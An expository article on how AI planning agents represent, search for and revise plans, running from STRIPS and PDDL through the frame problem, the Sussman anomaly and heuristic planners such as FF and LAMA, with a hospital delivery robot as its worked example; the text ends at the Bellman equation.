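# Goal-directed planning in AI agents: how plans are represented, chosen and revised

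## What a planning agent is

A planning agent is a system that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results and acts on the one it selects, which is called its plan. It may be a robot, a program that carries out transactions on the web, or a language-model agent, which is a language model running in a loop with tools. To compare courses of action, the agent needs a model, which describes how its actions change the world, and a goal, which is a condition to bring about or maintain. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a recent textbook, describe planning as choosing and organising actions that can achieve a goal. Nau (2025), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, the lecture slides for the same book, says that planning relies on prediction and search. He adds that it need not involve consciousness. When researchers speak of an agent's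 "beliefs", they mean its record of the state of the world.

### Planning and reacting

Plenty of purposeful behaviour involves no planning. *Automated Planning and Acting*, by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, begins with three examples of a bird's behaviour. In the first, the bird moves its eyes, head and body to keep a target in view. In the second, it bends a piece of wire into a hook and fetches food that was out of reach. In the third, it drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises far enough for it to pick up a floating worm. Tracking the target serves a purpose, but the book classes it as more reactive than deliberate because the bird is closely coordinating movement and sensing. Dropping a single stone brings no food, so it makes sense only as part of a series whose combined effect the bird somehow anticipates.

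In the experiment Nau describes, a New Caledonian crow tried to pull up a bucket of food with a wire, failed, bent the wire into a hook and then succeeded. But these crows also make hooks from sticks and leaves in the wild. Some of what looks like foresight may therefore be an old skill applied to a new material, and an observer who sees only the successful hook cannot easily tell how much.

The same difficulty arises with machines, because a designer can build a great deal of foresight into fixed rules. A vending machine or a driverless train works without supervision but does not deliberate. Its designer worked out in advance which situations could occur and what the machine should do in each. In other situations, the machine enters a failure mode and a person has to take over. A robot lawnmower, for example, can handle a fair variety of lawns but may stop working properly on a steep slope.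 Whether a machine plans depends on whether it compares possible futures while it is running, rather than relying on comparisons its designer made beforehand, and has little to do with how clever its behaviour looks.

Ghallab and colleagues treat deliberation as a matter of degree. An agent needs more of it the more it has to manage without an operator and the more its tasks and surroundings vary. The boundary between deliberation and routine can also shift for a given agent, since learning can turn a complex piece of deliberation into a low-level routine.

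Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI International) developed from 1966 to 1972, combined both kinds of control. It was an electronics rack on wheels, with a television camera and a range finder, that moved among large painted blocks in half a dozen rooms. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, calls its model of that world the heart of the software. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, an account partly by members of the original team, explain that its simpler skills ran on tables of conditions and responses. To get through a doorway, the program acted on the first condition in the table that held. If Shakey was in front of an open door, it drove through; if it was near an open door, it lined up with it; if it was near a door in an unknown state, it took a picture. The program then started again from the top of the table. With such tables alone,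 Shakey could have reached only goals that a single preprogrammed action could achieve. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planner they were still building that could combine actions. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would turn a description of the present world into one in which the goal held, for instance that some box was at place b. Another program, PLANEX, monitored the execution and replanned when something went wrong. The results were modest compared with the project's hopes, and Feigenbaum guesses that Shakey never covered a kilometre in total. But most modern planners still use STRIPS's way of describing actions, or one derived from it.

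### A hospital robot

A hospital robot can illustrate the parts of such an agent. It starts its shift at depot D, where its charger is. It carries medicine for ward A and linen for ward B, and it must end at D. Driving uses 4 battery units between D and A, 3 between A and B, and 5 between D and B, in either direction. Loading and unloading use no battery. A full charge is 12 units, and charging takes the rest of the shift, so the robot has one charge for its deliveries.

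Suppose first that the robot follows a fixed rule: deliver one item, return to the depot, then deliver the next. It drives to ward A and back, which uses 8 units of charge and leaves 4. It then can't reach ward B, which is 5 units away. The rule doesn't take the battery into account, though it would be sensible for a robot with a larger one.

A better rule is "Go to the nearest ward that is still waiting, and return to the depot when none is." It takes the robot from D to A, then to B and home again, using exactly 12 units. But it works because of the distances in this hospital. If the stretch from A to B took 4 units instead of 3, the robot would reach B with 4 units left and a 5-unit drive ahead of it. It would have had no warning, because following the rule doesn't involve adding up the units needed for the whole trip.

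A planning robot adds it up before it moves. Its model holds the three driving costs and the size of the battery, along with facts so plain that they are easy to overlook, such as that medicine unloaded at A is afterwards at A. From these it can work out what each route would lead to:

| Route | Units needed | Result on a charge of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| D-A-B-D | 12 | Both deliveries, robot back at D |
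| D-B-A-D | 12 | Both deliveries, robot back at D |
| D-A-D | 8 | Medicine only, robot back at D |
| D-B-D | 10 | Linen only, robot back at D |
| D-A-D-B-D | 18 | Medicine only, battery empty on the way to B |

Two routes achieve everything, and the robot chooses D-A-B-D and commits to it. As long as nothing has changed, comparing the routes again at every corridor junction would use computing time and give the same answer. Commitment also gives the wheels a destination and provides a prediction to compare against in a later check. Belief-desire-intention agents, a family of agent programs, keep a separate record of such commitments.

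The model leaves out nearly everything about the hospital. "Driving from D to A costs 4 units" doesn't mention doors, trolleys or people. Ghallab and colleagues distinguish between descriptive models, which specify what an action results in, and operational models, which specify how to perform it. Someone who plans to take a book from a shelf considers whether it is within reach and whether a hand is free. The space for their fingers around the book matters only when their hand gets there. Planning with all the detail would be very slow, and much of it is unknown at the time of planning. A plan can therefore be correct according to the model and still fail in the corridor, so the agent has to keep checking after it sets off.

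### Once round the loop

The robot begins its shift by reading its sensors, which show that it is at D, that the battery holds 12 units and that both items are on board. It then updates its beliefs. Some come straight from the sensors, but others are assumptions. For example, it assumes that the corridor between A and B is open because it was open yesterday. An agent rarely has all the information it needs, and some of what it has recorded may be out of date, so it must often act on reasonable guesses.

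Next, the robot chooses its goals. The staff have given it three conditions to meet (medicine at A, linen at B, robot at D), and it can adopt all three because one charge is enough to meet them. It then makes the plan shown in the table.

To act on a plan, an agent has to break its steps into smaller actions. In an example by Ghallab and colleagues, a robot that has to bring an object to another room plans with large steps such as "navigate to", "fetch" and "deliver", and breaks each one down when it reaches it. For "open door", it identifies the type of door, moves close to the knob, grasps it, turns it and pulls. The robot works out these details at the door, where it can perceive what kind of door it is. The hospital robot would treat "drive to A" in the same way.

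When the robot reaches A, it checks its battery. The model predicted 8 units left, which is exactly what the rest of the route needs. If the battery shows 8, the robot drives on. If it shows 7, because a crowded corridor forced a detour, the plan no longer works. Checking at A matters because the robot can still get home from there for 4 units. If it had driven on to B without checking, it would have had 4 units left and needed 5. Whether the reading at A is 8 or 7, it is a new observation, and the loop starts again.

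In practice the stages overlap. Ghallab and colleagues hold that an agent finishes deliberating before it starts to act only in exceptional circumstances. Their example is a hotel guest going from breakfast to his room. He sees that the lift is not on his floor and takes the stairs, and after a few steps realises that his key is still on the breakfast table. He hardly needs a plan for getting to his room, yet he makes choices and watches what he is doing the whole way. They also point out that making small mistakes and trying again often takes less effort than thorough modelling. This applies to the guest, who loses a minute, but much less to the hospital robot, whose plan leaves no spare battery units for recovering from a mistake.

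### Goals, utilities and subgoals

A goal either holds or does not. This makes it easy to state and check, but it also means that a goal does not distinguish among the many outcomes that satisfy it. Both 12-unit routes leave the medicine at A, the linen at B and the robot at D, so the three goals give no reason to prefer one route to the other.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent looks for the outcome with the highest number. For example, the function might favour routes on which the robot drives less before delivering the medicine. The medicine arrives after 4 units of driving on D-A-B-D and after 8 on D-B-A-D, so this function breaks the tie in favour of D-A-B-D. A utility function can also rank outcomes in which something has gone wrong. The list of three goals does not settle whether delivering medicine without linen is better than delivering linen without medicine.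 A utility function does, provided that somebody has supplied sensible numbers, including for outcomes that nobody had in mind at the time. A list of goals carries a similar risk because it may omit something that matters. For instance, a robot could meet all three goals while scraping the paint off every door frame on its route.

Goals also differ in where they come from. A final goal is one that the agent is programmed to pursue for its own sake; in this example, the staff supplied all three. A subgoal is one that the agent adopts because it helps to reach another goal. Nilsson and Fikes's planner generated subgoals by looking for an action that would reduce the difference between the present situation and the goal. If the conditions for that action did not yet hold, bringing them about became the next problem to solve. The hospital robot can unload medicine at A only when it is at A, so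 being at A becomes a subgoal. Another subgoal is to arrive at B with at least 5 units in the battery. No one at the hospital asked for this, but it follows from the requirement to end the shift at the depot.

The same condition can be a final goal in one situation and a subgoal in another. Being at D is a final goal at the end of the shift, but it is a subgoal when the robot has left the linen behind and must return for it before going to ward B. An agent has no reason to pursue a subgoal once the goal it serves is gone. If ward A cancels its order, the robot has no further reason to drive there, and a robot that went anyway would be treating being at ward A as a final goal.

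Since D-A-B-D uses the whole charge, a small change can make the plan fail. The goals may turn out to be impossible to meet together. If the battery starts the shift at 11 units, the robot can make either delivery and return, or make both deliveries without returning, but it cannot make both and return. The world may also change during the trip. If the corridor from A to B closes while the robot is at A with 8 units left, the only other route to B goes back through D and takes 9 units. Finally, the instructions may change. When the robot is halfway to B, a nurse may tell it to stop where it is or to take the linen somewhere else. The plan is then the wrong one to carry out, even though the map is still right and the battery reading matches the model's prediction.

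## How actions, goals and plans are represented

Before the robot can compare routes, someone has to describe the hospital in a form a program can use. Most planning research starts from a formal description called the classical planning task. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition function γ takes a state and an action and gives the resulting state. It is undefined if the agent cannot carry out the action in that state. The initial state is s₀, and G is the set of goal states. The agent needs to reach only one of them.

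A plan is then a list of actions a₁, …, a_T. Applying them in order gives s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂) and so on. The plan is executable if γ is defined at every step, and it is valid if, in addition, the final state s_T belongs to G. The robot's route D-A-B-D consists of five actions:

| Action | Robot | Medicine | Linen | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | D | on board | on board | 12 |
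| Drive to A | A | on board | on board | 8 |
| Unload medicine | A | A | on board | 8 |
| Drive to B | B | A | on board | 5 |
| Unload linen | B | A | B | 5 |
| Drive to D | D | A | B | 0 |

This plan is valid. Of the routes compared earlier, D-A-D is executable but not valid, because the linen stays on board. D-A-D-B-D isn't executable, because the battery is too low for the third drive. A program that steps through a plan this way, called a validator, can report which action failed and which condition was missing. It doesn't have to search, so checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one.

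### STRIPS and PDDL

Listing every state would be possible for this robot, which has 156 of them (three places, thirteen battery levels, and each item either on board or delivered). But every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number, and thirty such facts would take it past 160 billion. STRIPS, the planner that Nilsson and Fikes designed for Shakey, avoids the list by treating a state as a collection of facts and an action as a small change to that collection. Driving from D to A on a full battery looks like this:

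- **Preconditions:** robot at D; battery at 12
- **Add:** robot at A; battery at 8
- **Delete:** robot at D; battery at 12

An action is applicable if all its preconditions are among the current facts. To get the next state, the planner removes the facts on the action's delete list, then adds those on its add list. For a state s and an action a, the next state is s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

With variables, one description covers all drives. The action drive(x, y, m, n) takes the robot from x to y, with m units of battery before the drive and n after. Another precondition is that the map contains an entry for that drive and those battery levels. The map has no entry for driving from D to B on 4 units, so the robot can't use the action in that case.

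Even a small omission from the lists can make a wrong plan count as correct. If the designer forgot to put "robot at D" on the delete list, the robot would be at both D and A in the model. A plan that left it in ward A would then count as bringing it home.

A STRIPS goal is also a collection of facts, and every state that contains them all is a goal state. A goal can therefore express "medicine at A" but not "never enter ward C", because a route through C can end in the same state as a route around it.

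The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) gives such descriptions a standard notation. Researchers developed it mainly for the International Planning Competition, which compares planners on the same problems. In PDDL, the robot's drive action could read:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from)
                     (>= (battery) (cost ?from ?to)))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to)
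               (not (robot-at ?from))
               (decrease (battery) (cost ?from ?to))))
```

This belongs in a domain description, which holds the kinds of facts and actions that every problem in the domain shares. A separate problem description lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. To send the robot round a different hospital, a designer would change the distances in the problem description and leave the drive action unchanged. *PDDL* (McDermott, Ghallab and colleagues, 1998), the language's first manual, describes it as meant to express the "physics" of a domain. The language leaves out the "advice" that most planners also need about how to look for a plan.

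PDDL has expanded with successive planning competitions. The arithmetic in the drive action uses features of PDDL2.1, the version for the 2002 competition. In 2006, PDDL3.0 added constraints on the whole course of a plan, such as "never enter ward C", and goals that a plan may leave unmet. Planners do not necessarily support new features, though. According to the Australian National University's guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners supported only the STRIPS part of the language or a small extension of it.

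A plan's validity is harder to define when actions take time and overlap. Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, gave rules for checking whether such a plan is valid. Other researchers objected that these rules were a checking procedure, which was more complicated than a definition should be. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) gave a definition in Isabelle/HOL, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer.

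### The frame problem

The delete and add lists also provide an answer to a problem in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving it changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. In classical logic, the two rules don't establish the expected conclusion that the object in the garden is blue, because they leave open the possibility that moving an object also changes its colour.

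The obvious way to represent what an action leaves unchanged is to add a statement for each unaffected property. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N statements, or nearly 1,000 for 20 actions and 50 properties. The frame problem is how to represent actions without writing all these statements. Nilsson and Fikes knew the difficulty from an earlier system by their colleague Cordell Green, which needed an explicit statement that objects stay put when the robot moves. After each move, the system might have to prove that a particular box was still in its place.

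In STRIPS, anything not included in an action's lists stays as it was. This saves a great deal of work, but it makes the planner depend on the lists being complete. Suppose a nurse at the depot, D, leaves a clipboard on the robot's lid, and the robot then drives to ward A. The action's lists don't include the clipboard, so the model still places it at D. If someone then asks the robot to fetch the clipboard, a validator will approve a plan that goes to D, where there is no clipboard.

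PDDL can handle this case with conditional effects, such as "if an object is on the robot, it moves with the robot". But the designer has to think of the rule, and the robot has to know that the clipboard is on its lid.

The original design had a related difficulty. A program might work out from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and store that as a further fact. When one box moves, this fact also has to be deleted, even though the action's delete list names only the box's position. Nilsson and Fikes therefore required each derived fact to carry a record of the basic facts it depended on.

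Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, call their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and add that a satisfactory formal account took many years. They also point out that STRIPS allowed only one action at a time, treated actions as instantaneous, and assumed that nothing changed except through the planned actions. The last assumption often fails in a hospital corridor, where other people leave trolleys.

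Logicians have since more or less solved the technical problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some philosophers think a deeper problem remains, which is how a robot could determine that it has revised all the beliefs its action affects. Checking only the relevant beliefs doesn't settle this, because relevance depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant change is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf underneath is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard. One reply is that people also fail to foresee consequences they could have worked out, so perhaps a robot doesn't need a guarantee that it has revised every affected belief. I think this is a fair reply for a robot making tea, but it doesn't explain how to choose which beliefs to check.

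### Sequences

A sequence of actions is the easiest kind of plan to check, but it contains no instructions for an unexpected outcome. After a detour, the next action in the robot's list would still be "drive to D", even if too little charge remained.

Shakey's designers dealt with this by working out what must be true at each point for the rest of the plan to work. Fikes and Nilsson call these conditions a kernel and compute them backwards from the goal. Before its final drive, the hospital robot must be at B with at least 5 units, the medicine must be at A and the linen at B. Before the drive from A to B, the robot must be at A with at least 8 units and the linen on board, and the medicine must already be at A. The plan still works if anything else differs from the prediction.

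After each action, Shakey's monitor tested the kernels, starting from the end of the plan, and continued from the latest one that held. With the same monitor, the hospital robot could skip unloading at A and drive on if a nurse has already taken the medicine off. If unloading fails, the kernel for unloading still holds, so the robot tries again. If the battery shows 7 units at A, no kernel holds and the robot needs a new plan.

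### Partial orders and the Sussman anomaly

A sequence also fixes the order of steps even when the order may not matter. If the robot had to load the medicine and the linen before leaving the depot, it could load either one first. A partial-order plan contains only the orderings it needs. It also contains causal links, which record what each step is for. Each link consists of a condition, the step that makes it true, and the later step that needs it. For example, "unload linen" needs the linen to be on board, and "load linen" makes that true.

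The standard illustration is a puzzle with three blocks, which Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024) traces to Gerald Sussman's doctoral dissertation of 1973. Block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh conclude that a planner can't simply plan for each subgoal and join the results. Suppose the subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C", and C starts on top of A. If the agent begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it can't move B onto C without taking A off again. If it begins with "B on C", it needs only one move, but A is then at the bottom of a stack of three, which the agent has to take apart to reach A. STRIPS did find plans for such problems, but inefficient ones.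 Achieving "A on B" first, undoing it and then redoing it takes five moves, when three are enough.

Causal links show how two steps in the plan can conflict. The plan must move A onto B and B onto C. Moving B requires that B is clear, which is true at the start, so a causal link runs from the start to that step. Moving A onto B first would break the link, because B would no longer be clear. Planning researchers call a step that could break a link a threat. A planner can remove a threat by placing the step before the link begins or after it ends. Nothing can come before the start, so A must move onto B after B moves onto C.

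The agent also has to clear A by moving C to the table, which requires C to be clear. C is clear at the start, which gives another link. Moving B onto C threatens that link, so B must move after C. The only order left is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The agent begins work on "A on B", interrupts it to achieve "B on C", and then finishes "A on B".

In *Solving the Sussman Anomaly using the POP Algorithm*, Dyer works through a version of the problem in which picking up a block and putting it down are separate actions. This creates a further threat, because the agent has only one hand and picking up A would occupy it when the agent needs it for B. The planner therefore puts off picking up A.

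Finding a shortest plan for stacking blocks is hard in general. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) found that the difficulty comes from a situation they call a deadlock, rather than from interacting subgoals like those in Sussman's puzzle. Without a deadlock, a simple method finds a shortest plan even when subgoals interact in this way.

Before execution, a planner can check that every precondition has a causal link and that no step threatens any of these links. If both conditions hold, any order that respects the recorded constraints gives a valid plan. When something goes wrong, the links show which later steps are affected. For example, if the linen falls off on the way to A, this breaks the link supporting "unload linen" but not the links supporting the delivery of the medicine.

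### Policies and belief states

A Markov decision process allows an action to have several possible results, rather than the single predicted result assumed so far. It consists of states, actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward or cost for each step. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as the hospital robot's battery level. A policy π gives an action π(s) for every state s.

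Suppose the corridor from A to B is crowded one time in five, and crossing it when crowded uses 4 units instead of 3. The sequence D-A-B-D has a 0.8 probability of success. A policy can include an action for arriving at B with 4 units left, such as delivering the linen and then calling a porter. A designer can calculate a policy's probability of success and expected energy use before the robot sets off, and may accept a plan whose probability of success is above some threshold.

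A policy needs no special treatment for unlikely outcomes, because the robot looks up the action for whatever state it is in. However, a policy for this robot needs up to 156 entries, compared with five actions in the sequence, and computing a good policy takes more work than finding a single route. A policy also covers only the states in the model, so if a wheel comes off and the model has no state for that, the robot has no action to look up.

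To look up a state, the agent must also know which state it is in. When it cannot see everything that matters, it can plan with a belief state, which is either the set of states it might be in or a probability for each. Suppose the robot cannot tell from the depot whether the corridor between A and B is open. Its belief state contains both possibilities. It can drive to A, unload the medicine and look. If the corridor is open, it drives on to B and then home; otherwise, it returns to D with 4 units left.

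Before execution, the robot can check each branch against every state it considers possible. Here it can guarantee that the medicine will arrive and that it will get home, but not that the linen will arrive. Such a plan needs actions that gather information as well as actions that change the world, because without the look at A the robot would not know which branch to follow. The plan fails if the actual state is one the robot did not consider, for example if the corridor is open but the door to ward B is locked.

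### Recipes and written plans

An agent can also take its plans from a library of stored recipes. Each recipe has a triggering event, a condition under which it applies, and a body of steps, some of which may be tasks for other recipes. For example, when a ward requests an item, the hospital robot might use a recipe that applies if the battery is sufficient for the round trip and whose steps are to drive there, unload and return. Belief-desire-intention agents typically use such recipes.

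A designer can test each recipe in advance, and at run time the agent only has to check the trigger and the condition. But that check covers only one recipe, not the whole shift. After a separate trip to A, the recipe's condition stops the robot from setting out for B with too little charge, but the robot won't discover that one trip could have served both wards. If a step fails, the agent can use another recipe with the same trigger, such as asking a porter to take the linen, but only if the designer has written one.

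A language model can write a plan as ordinary text: "Take the medicine to A, continue to B with the linen, then go back to the depot." People can read this, but a validator can't check it until the sentences are translated into defined actions with a model of their effects. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave language models plain-English descriptions of 50 tasks, turned the answers into formal actions, and checked them against PDDL models that the language models never saw. In one of their domains, moving a hospital patient leaves the old bed dirty, and a plan has to account for that.

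Four language models were tested with six prompting methods. Depending on the method, between 46% and 64% of their plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions did not hold. Such plans made up 89% of the failures, and plans that ran to the end but missed the goal were much rarer. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were old and not trained for long reasoning, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer systems. The failures show why reading a plan for plausibility is a weak check, since a single unmet precondition is easy to miss in a list of actions that leads sensibly towards the goal.

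A language model can also write its plan as a program. Some checks are then easier, because a programmer can run the program in a simulator before the robot moves. The program can also contain branches, such as returning to the depot if the battery shows less than 8 units at A. But the tests cover only the situations the tester sets up, and if no branch covers a situation, the program may stop with an error or carry on regardless. With a text list, the language model usually has to read the new observation and write new steps. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest placing a validator between the agent and the world to block inapplicable actions. The agent would then receive an error message and could try something else, though they leave open whether it would recover.

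## How a planner searches for a plan

To find the robot's route D-A-B-D, a planner has to discover which sequence of actions leads from the initial state to the goal.

### Why planning is hard

The number of states doubles with every yes-or-no fact, so a problem with 100 such facts has about 10³⁰ states. A program that examined a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to examine them all. A cleverer program can often ignore most of the states. But Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan at all is PSPACE-complete, which is a strong reason to doubt that any program can ignore most states on every problem.

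PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows like n² or n³ with the size n of the problem, rather than like 2ⁿ. STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems in the class, and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

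A plan may be too long to store, but a program can find out whether it exists without storing it. To test whether some plan of at most 1,024 steps leads from one state to another, the program tries each state as the halfway point and checks whether 512 steps are enough for each half. It splits those halves in the same way, down to single steps. It never stores more than about ten halfway points at once, though it may run for an extremely long time. This method shows that planning is in PSPACE. Bylander showed that planning is among the hardest problems in PSPACE by translating computations with limited memory into planning problems, turning each step the computer could take into an action. The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

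All this concerns the worst case, which a hospital robot may never meet. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, examined the kinds of problem that researchers used to test planners and concluded that a program could in principle find some plan quickly for almost all of them. In block stacking, for example, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, even though finding a shortest plan is hard. Designers of practical planners therefore usually give up the guarantee of an optimal plan and use a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, to decide where to search first.

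### Estimates from an easier problem

A route finder can use the straight-line distance as its heuristic, but a general planner must work one out from the action descriptions. In *Planning as heuristic search*, Bonet and Geffner (2001) did this by ignoring the delete lists. In this relaxed problem, a fact that has become true stays true. Any real plan also works in the relaxed problem, so the length of the shortest relaxed plan never overestimates the length of the shortest real one. A heuristic with this property is called admissible.

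For the hospital robot, driving from D to A normally deletes "robot at D" and "battery at 12". Without these deletions, the robot is at both D and A after the drive, and its battery is still full. It can deliver the medicine after a drive of 4 units and the linen after another 3. The third goal, being at D, already holds because "robot at D" was never deleted. The relaxed plan therefore takes 7 units, while the real one takes 12 because it includes the 5-unit drive back to D.

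Finding the cheapest relaxed plan is still NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Bonet and Geffner therefore estimated the cost of each fact separately. Starting from state s, with c(a) as the cost of action a:

cost(p) = 0 if p is already true in s; otherwise the minimum, over all actions a that add p, of c(a) + cost(preconditions of a)

This gives 4 for "medicine at A", 5 for "linen at B" and 0 for "robot at D". The planner can then take the largest of these costs, which is h-max, or add them up, which is h-add. (It combines the preconditions of an action in the same way.)

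| Estimate for the robot's first state | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| h-max | largest of 4, 5 and 0 | 5 |
| Cheapest relaxed plan | 4 + 3 | 7 |
| h-add | 4 + 5 + 0 | 9 |
| True cost | 4 + 3 + 5 | 12 |

H-max is admissible, but it counts only the goal with the highest estimate. H-add comes closest here, partly by luck, because it counts separate trips from D to A and from D to B, which makes up for some of the missing drive home. It can also overestimate. If both items were for ward A and the robot could stay there, h-add would be 8, although one drive of 4 units would be enough.

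Ignoring deletions can also produce relaxed plans that make no practical sense. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) applied planning to business processes, including handling customer quotes. Most actions on a quote require that it is not yet archived, but a relaxed plan can archive the quote first and still process it afterward.

At the 1998 planning competition, Bonet and Geffner's planner HSP, which used such estimates, still solved 82 of the 140 first-round problems, while its three rivals solved 63 or 64 each. However, HSP was often slower and sometimes found longer plans.

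### A* and greedy best-first search

A* (pronounced "A star") and greedy best-first search both keep a list of states they have reached but not yet explored. At each step, the planner removes the most promising state from the list, applies every possible action to it and adds the resulting states to the list. A* ranks a state by f = g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the state and h is the estimated cost of getting from it to the goal. Greedy search ranks it by h alone.

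Suppose the robot unloads on arrival and the planner uses the cheapest relaxed plan for h. A* then proceeds as follows:

1. From D, the robot can drive to A (f = 4 + 7 = 11) or to B (f = 5 + 7 = 12). A* explores A first.
2. From A, it can drive to B (f = 7 + 5 = 12) or back to D with the linen still on board (f = 8 + 7 = 15).
3. Two states now share the lowest f, 12. A* can settle the tie by choosing the one with the lower h, in which the robot is at B after both deliveries. From there it can drive home (f = 12 + 0 = 12) or back to A. At A it would have 2 units left, too few for any drive, so A* discards that state.
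4. A* takes the state in which the robot is home, sees that all three goals hold, and stops. Every other state on the list has an f of at least 12. Because h never overestimates, no plan through those states can cost less than 12.

In greedy search, A and B tie at the start, since h is 7 for both. If the search takes the drive with the lower cost, it goes to A, then B, then D, and finds the same plan. But it stops there without establishing that no other plan has a lower cost. On large problems greedy search is usually much faster, because A* has to explore every state whose f is below the cost of the best plan.

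Weighted A* lies between A* and greedy best-first search. It uses f = g + W·h, and a larger W makes the search greedier. If the heuristic is admissible, the resulting plan costs at most W times the minimum. Bonet and Geffner set W to 5 in HSP2, the successor to HSP, and found that values between 2 and 10 made little difference. HSP2 used h-add, which can overestimate, so this bound did not apply.

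The state with f = 15 shows how the relaxation can mislead a search. The robot is at D with 4 units left and the linen on board, and it can no longer reach B. Yet h is 7, the same as at the start of the shift. In the relaxed problem, the robot spends its 4 units driving to A, still has them afterwards, and uses them again to drive to B. This state is a dead end, meaning that no plan leads from it to the goal. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains that a planner can safely discard a state if even the relaxed problem has no solution there. However, many dead ends do have a relaxed solution, so this test misses them.

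An unsolvable problem can also have a relaxed plan. If the stretch from A to B took 4 units, the robot could not make both deliveries and return, but there would still be a relaxed plan with an ordinary cost of 8. The planner would learn that no real plan exists only when it ran out of states to explore. That takes almost no time with this robot's 156 states, but it could take trillions of years with 10³⁰ states.

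### FF and LAMA

FF (Fast-Forward) did best of the fully automatic planners at the 2000 competition. It builds an actual relaxed plan instead of adding up separate estimates for each goal. Starting with the facts that hold now, it adds everything that one action could make true, then everything that a further action could make true, until all the goals appear. It then works backwards, choosing an action for each goal and for each precondition that does not yet hold. An action that serves two goals counts only once. Hoffmann and Nebel give an example with two goals that share a precondition, where h-add estimates four steps and FF correctly finds three.

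For the hospital robot, FF's relaxed plan has four actions: drive from D to A, drive from D to B, and unload at each ward. FF counts actions, so its estimate is 4, while the real plan has five. This relaxed plan would use 9 battery units, more than the minimum of 7. FF doesn't look for the relaxed plan that uses the least battery, because that would take too long.

FF also uses an unusual search method called enforced hill-climbing. From the current state, it checks states one action away, then two, and so on, until it finds one with a lower estimate. It adds the actions leading there to its plan and never goes back to change them. At the start of the shift, driving to either ward leaves the estimate at 4. Driving to A and unloading reduces it to 3, so FF can add those two actions to the plan and continue from there. Each of the next three actions lowers the estimate by one.

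FF also uses the relaxed plan to choose which actions to try. Suppose a robot is holding two balls that it has to take to the next room. It can move there or drop either ball in the current room, but the relaxed plan begins with the move, so FF considers only that. Ignoring the other actions can exclude every real solution, and enforced hill-climbing can get stuck in a dead end. If hill-climbing fails, FF starts over with greedy best-first search over all the actions.

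LAMA won the 2008 competition, in which planners had 30 minutes to find the lowest-cost plan they could. Researchers now also compare language models against it. Its main addition is landmarks, conditions that every plan must make true at some point. For example, a box that has to go to another city by air must at some point be at the airport, and later in a plane. LAMA estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks still to come (Richter and Westphal, 2014, *The LAMA Planner*). The hospital robot begins with four: being at A, being at B, and the two deliveries. Once it leaves the depot, being at D counts again, because it is a goal that no longer holds. Deciding whether a given fact is a landmark can be as hard as planning itself, so LAMA looks only for those it can identify quickly.

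LAMA uses greedy search to find any plan, then runs weighted A* with smaller and smaller weights to find lower-cost ones. Each time it finds a better plan, it restarts from the initial state. Richter and Westphal explain why with a grid on which the heuristic makes the left side look better than it is. The first search goes left and finds a path of cost 6, although there is a path of cost 5 to the right. If the search continues from where it stopped, it examines many states near the end of the first path and finds another path of cost 6. Restarting lets the search correct its mistaken first move, so it soon finds the path of cost 5.

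Searching for low-cost plans can also make it harder to find any plan. In Richter and Westphal's tests, a version of FF's heuristic that took costs into account did significantly worse than one that only counted actions, which solved far more problems in some domains. Actions that cost nothing, such as the hospital robot's unloading, are especially difficult because a search can keep adding them without raising the plan's cost. LAMA therefore adds the estimated number of actions to the estimated cost. It ranks two actions costing 1 each (2 + 2 = 4) ahead of five that cost nothing (5 + 0 = 5).

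### Uncertain outcomes

When an action can have several results, the planner has to weigh them by their probabilities. The Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value V(s) of a state as the total reward an agent can expect from there if it always chooses the best action:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. For a single shift, γ can be 1.

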